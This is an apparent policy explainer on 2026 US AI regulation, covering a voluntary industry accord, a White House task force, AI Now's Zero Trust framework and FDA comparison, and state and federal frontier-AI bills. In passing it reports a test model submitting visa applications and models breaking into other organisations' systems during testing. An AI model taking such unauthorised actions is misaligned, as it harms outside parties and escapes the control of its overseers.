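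The accord's biggest improvement is in checking whether companies comply. In 2023 the companies promised to let independent experts help test their models, but assigned nobody to check whether they kept their word. The accord assigns this to three groups, one of them outside the company. But the company still hires the auditor, so West's and AI Now's objections to industry-funded audits apply here too. The auditors' reports go to the board, and unless companies choose to publish them, outsiders may find it harder to judge compliance with the accord than with the 2023 promises.

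### Deadlines and follow-up

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

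These are much more precise than most of the 2023 promises. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, and not having hired one would be a clear breach. The precision might also make it easier for the FTC to bring a deception case. But Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

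The government is also following up in a way it didn't in 2023. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, one of its vice chairs will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks and other incidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and its leaders did not specify in their warning what would happen to a company that reported late.

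The task force may also hand more of the work back to industry. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may let company leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already planning one. This fits earlier federal policy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes two Trump administration executive actions as setting a "voluntary, security-focused, adoption-first" approach.

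### Critics and supporters

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord sets December deadlines for internal standards, but each company still decides how strict its standards are.

Wheeler had made the general argument before the accord in *The empty national AI policy framework*, where he wrote that "power does not regulate itself" and that democratic institutions should write the rules. His employer, the Brookings Institution, discloses that Google, Amazon and Meta are among its donors, so at least this criticism doesn't serve its funders. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers, which he blames for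 unsafe decisions.

On the other side, Londono of the Cato Institute welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start" and that more would follow. Supporters can also point out that the companies went from a two-page text to dated tasks in a little over nine weeks, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson described an earlier House task force's legislative proposals as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

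A joint agreement could also ease the competitive pressure that Wildeford describes, since all six companies have accepted the same checks. But the accord has no penalty for cutting corners, and Microsoft and Amazon haven't promised to follow it. The first real test will come when an auditor finds a fault that would delay an important release.

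## What binding rules does the AI Now Institute propose instead?

The AI Now Institute set out its alternative to voluntary commitments in the Zero Trust framework of August 2023, which it wrote with Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The framework has three principles: enforce existing laws now, write simple bright-line rules, and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. Ben Winters, who worked on it at EPIC, told CyberScoop that the groups wanted to "flip the premise" that companies can regulate themselves. Because the framework is a joint document, West may not agree with every detail.

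### Enforcing existing law

The three groups start with laws already in force. A lender whose software unfairly turns down Black applicants, for example, may already be violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The groups also want the FTC and the Justice Department to use competition law against AI companies that bundle products or sign exclusive deals. And they want officials to support people who sue over harm from AI, partly by arguing that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect the makers of generative AI.

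States have since used existing law against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle accusations by 47 states that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. Meta also agreed to change its designs for underage users. The case was about social media, but the three groups stress that AI companies are not exempt from existing law either.

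Kak called the Meta settlement "the least they can do". In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), she said that "we cannot be relying on fines" or litigation after the harm has happened, and wanted rules aimed at the business model. She is right that the money came too late for the children concerned. In the introduction to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), West and Kak wrote that fines often amount to "a budget line" for rich technology companies, but that description is hard to apply to a penalty of $12 billion. A fine this large may well deter other firms, even if it arrives late.

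### Bright-line rules

A bright-line rule forbids or requires something outright. A regulator enforcing one only has to show that a company did the forbidden thing, without measuring how much harm it caused. The framework would ban the following uses of AI:

- recognising emotions, or using biometric data to infer someone's state of mind
- predictive policing
- identifying people remotely from biometric data, including by facial recognition in public places
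- social scoring
- hiring, firing or managing workers entirely by machine

It would also ban some uses of generative AI, such as spreading fake sexual images of people without their consent or deceiving voters to keep them from voting.

An employer could still evade the ban on fully automated hiring by paying someone to click "approve" on hundreds of rejections an hour, and the framework doesn't specify how much human judgement is enough.

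Other bright lines concern data. Companies could collect sensitive data only when they strictly need it for a product the person has asked for, and could not use most personal data for a second purpose or pass it on. Surveillance-based advertising would be illegal. The groups see these rules as protecting competition as well as privacy, because they think the largest companies owe their dominance in AI mainly to the data they hold.

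The most drastic proposal is to separate cloud computing from AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the market for the computing power that large models need, and they also sell AI products. The framework would forbid dominant cloud providers from owning or having a financial interest in large-scale commercial AI products. Read literally, this would make Google choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models, and would have barred Microsoft from investing in OpenAI. The groups point out that the United States has imposed similar separations on railways, banks and telephone companies.

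They argue that the dual role pushes these companies to release unsafe products to stay ahead. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete just as hard without being dominant cloud providers. The separation might make the market fairer, but it probably wouldn't slow the race much.

### One product from design to monitoring

The third principle puts the burden of proof on companies. One of the framework's examples is a system for screening job applicants. Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads applications, scores them and gives the employer a ranked list.

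The bright-line rules would bar the software from studying an applicant's face for signs of nervousness, collecting biometric data or making the final decision by itself. During development, the company would have to write down the harms it could reasonably foresee and how it planned to reduce them. For example, a tool trained on an employer's past decisions might score women lower, so the company would need to compare scores for men and women with similar qualifications. The company would also have to show that the product works as advertised. If it promises better recruits, it would need evidence that people with high scores do the job better.

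The company would then take this evidence to a regulator, which could ask for more tests, inspect the system or order changes before approving it. A public version of the documents would go into a federal database. Once the tool was on sale, the company would have to assess its effects on civil rights and privacy every year, with independent auditors who had full access to the data. It would also have to run a simple complaints system and report serious risks quickly.

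The framework requires companies to tell "users" when they are dealing with AI and to explain how the system works. In its 2024 report, AI Now identified a problem with such rules. The user of a hiring tool is the employer who buys it, not the applicant being assessed. Notifying the employer does nothing for the applicant, who often can't refuse the assessment anyway.

The 2023 White House commitments would barely affect this product. Most of them cover only new models beyond the existing frontier, and software that scores job applications doesn't need one. If the company built its tool on such a model, the model's developer would have promised to test the model for bias and publish a report, but nobody would have promised to test the hiring tool. A rejected applicant could still sue under civil rights law, but without the test results and public documents that the framework would give her.

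The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 of 2021, which applies only in the city, as the first law in the country to regulate automated hiring software.

The company in this example might well be a start-up, and the cost of approval would burden small firms most. AI Now concedes that its documentation rules could make development more expensive, and that start-ups may fear giving larger rivals useful information about an unfinished product. It suggests investing in tools that make record-keeping easier, and asks whether regulators could publish the results of an assessment without publishing all the company's documents. These measures would only partly solve these problems, and the yearly audit would add to the cost.

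### The comparison with drug approval

The framework models this process on that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States. A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, applies to test it on people, runs three phases of trials and submits the results. The FDA approves about one in ten of the drugs that enter clinical trials.

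The three groups wrote that this was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", and that rules for AI would have to be faster and more flexible. AI Now then brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to examine the comparison, and West and Kak both took part. AI Now Institute's January memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), notes that the participants did not always agree. The full report, released that August, took no position on whether the country needs a new agency, though many participants had answered "No, at least not in that exact form."

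AI Now mainly admires the FDA's control over which drugs enter the market. A company that cannot sell a drug without approval has a strong reason to produce good evidence about it. Once the drug is on sale, the agency can still order a recall, but its power is much weaker. Congress built this system in response to disasters, requiring proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous elixir killed more than a hundred people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

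West's institute thinks AI policy has neglected the second requirement. A regulator cannot judge whether a product's benefits outweigh its harms if nobody has measured the benefits. The FDA and a drug company usually agree in advance on an "end point", a measurable result such as lower blood pressure. A hiring tool could have one too, perhaps how well recruits perform after a year. Choosing one is much harder for a chatbot that writes computer code, answers medical questions and helps children with homework.

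In its 2024 report, AI Now recommends FDA-style approval mainly for finished applications. It warns of "potentially intractable challenges" in applying such approval to the general-purpose models they are built on, because nobody can list all the possible harms of those models in advance. For these models, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and requiring at least clear documentation of the model and its training data. This is a retreat from the 2023 framework, which would have required developers of general-purpose language models to account "provably" for serious harms before release.

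*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports the later position, arguing that generative AI is too general and adaptable to be a good target for regulation. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, instead applies the FDA's methods directly to these models.

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless, but the FDA doesn't require that proof for drugs either. A regulator could test a model for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make biological weapons, and use monitoring to find harms that no one had predicted. Oversight would have to start before the model went on sale, because a check at the point of sale would not necessarily have prevented the 2026 incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

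Another objection is that approval delays useful products along with dangerous ones. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes in its 2024 report, call licensing and similar proposals a recipe for "technological stagnation". West and Kak themselves write that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition and lead to "bloat". Daniel Castro argues in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* that more capable AI could help researchers find security flaws and test safeguards, so holding it back also carries a safety risk. This is a good reason to approve security tools quickly, but it hardly applies to software that ranks job applicants. Castro is also arguing against a general slowdown, and he favours testing and monitoring.

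### What a regulator would need

The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. The FTC, which has done much of the enforcement against AI companies, had $430 million in 2023. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, since the FDA also oversees food, cosmetics and medical devices, but the FTC has to enforce competition and consumer protection law across most of the economy.

A regulator would need legal powers as well as money. AI Now lists the power to write binding rules, demand documents and testimony, and study an industry without first suspecting a particular company. It also mentions debarment, which lets the FDA ban people from the drug business for falsifying records. Congress would have to spell these powers out, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' long-standing practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A company could therefore more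 easily challenge a regulator that relied on a vague law.

A regulator would also need basic information that nobody now collects in full, such as which companies build AI systems and where their customers use them. The FDA has built such knowledge over decades by requiring companies to do research and then publishing much of what it learns.

Expert staff may be the hardest thing for a regulator to get. Agencies pay less than the companies they regulate, and officials who hope for an industry job later have a reason to be lenient. AI Now gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, who joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. Stricter rules on such moves can leave an agency unable to hire the best people. Industry fees can pay for more staff. By one 2022 estimate they fund 65% of the FDA's work, but the FDA then has to report to the companies on how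 it spends the money. An AI regulator would have an additional problem, because it would probably have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

AI Now describes these dangers well but hasn't solved them. They matter more for approval before release than for bright-line bans, because an agency without enough experts would either delay every product or approve products without looking closely.

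### West's doubts about licensing

In May 2023, after several speakers had proposed that the government license AI developers, West told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". In her comments, which the AI Now Institute republished, she worried that companies could announce they were licensed and carry on as usual, without "any real liability when these systems go wrong".

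This is an awkward position for an institute that wants companies to get approval before they release a product, because such approval is effectively a licence. AI Now concedes in its FDA report that FDA-style oversight could itself turn into "check-box certification". Some of the proposals she was criticising were also substantive. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an agency that could take a licence away, specific safety tests that models must pass, and independent audits.

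Her position is consistent if she objects to a licence that replaces liability. Under the framework, a company would still face annual audits after approval and could still be sued, and some products would be illegal however well they performed in tests. These conditions address her complaint about liability but don't guarantee that the tests would be demanding, so her warning applies to AI Now's plan as much as to Altman's.

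### State laws

By late 2026, California and New York had passed laws on the most advanced models, and Illinois had followed on 6 July. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They turn some of companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, but none requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

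The Illinois law goes furthest, requiring leading developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties from weapons that a model helped to make, and to have an outside auditor check every year that they follow it. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Illinois auditors will compare each company with its own standards, the weakness AI Now sees in many audits.

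Most of the law's duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million a year, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains, so small firms largely escape them. Disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and safety plans and audits on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Even so, the law firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers operate in all of them. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported.

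These laws would do nothing about a biased hiring tool. Colorado had a law that covered AI in decisions such as hiring, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the state, which agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court then blocked the law completely. By June, Colorado's lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). State law has therefore moved towards AI Now's position on outside checks, but much less on discrimination.

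In September 2026, five of the legislators behind the three frontier laws asked AI companies to negotiate a new voluntary agreement to limit the pace of development, with outsiders verifying compliance. They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agreement would not replace government action. West would agree with that, but these lawmakers clearly see more value in voluntary commitments than she does.

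### Weak federal law

In a 2025 article subtitled "Weak Regulation is as Bad as None", West, Brennan and Kak argued for bright-line rules, testing before release, limits on data collection and stronger competition law. They were answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called for a federal transparency standard. They agreed that companies should disclose more, and wanted this to apply to everyone who helps to build or supply an AI system, but they feared that his standard would displace stricter state laws.

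The subtitle is too sweeping. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds no clear evidence on whether weak rules make people more willing to accept strong ones or persuade them that the problem is solved. Weak rules seem able to help at the state level, since Illinois built on the California and New York laws and added audits. A weak federal law that displaced state laws would have prevented this, so the three writers' objection to preemption is better supported.

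In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. AI Now and many other organisations signed a letter against it, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signatories accepted that some of the draft's provisions were worthwhile, including transparency rules for the largest developers, but they wanted Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it".

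Some people who thought more highly of the draft came to a similar conclusion. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that preemption would make it do more harm than good.

A Senate draft from September is a harder case for West and her colleagues because it does more than require transparency. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block a release is close to what AI Now has asked for since 2023, and none of the three state frontier laws provides it. The June letter's signatories would accept preemption only if Congress offered far stronger protection in each area where it displaced state law.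 The Senate draft might meet that condition for catastrophic risks, but a power to block unsafe models wouldn't do much for someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

The National Governors Association has proposed federal rules for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in November in *‘Humans must stay in control’*. That would let Congress create a power to block dangerous models without stopping states from regulating hiring software.
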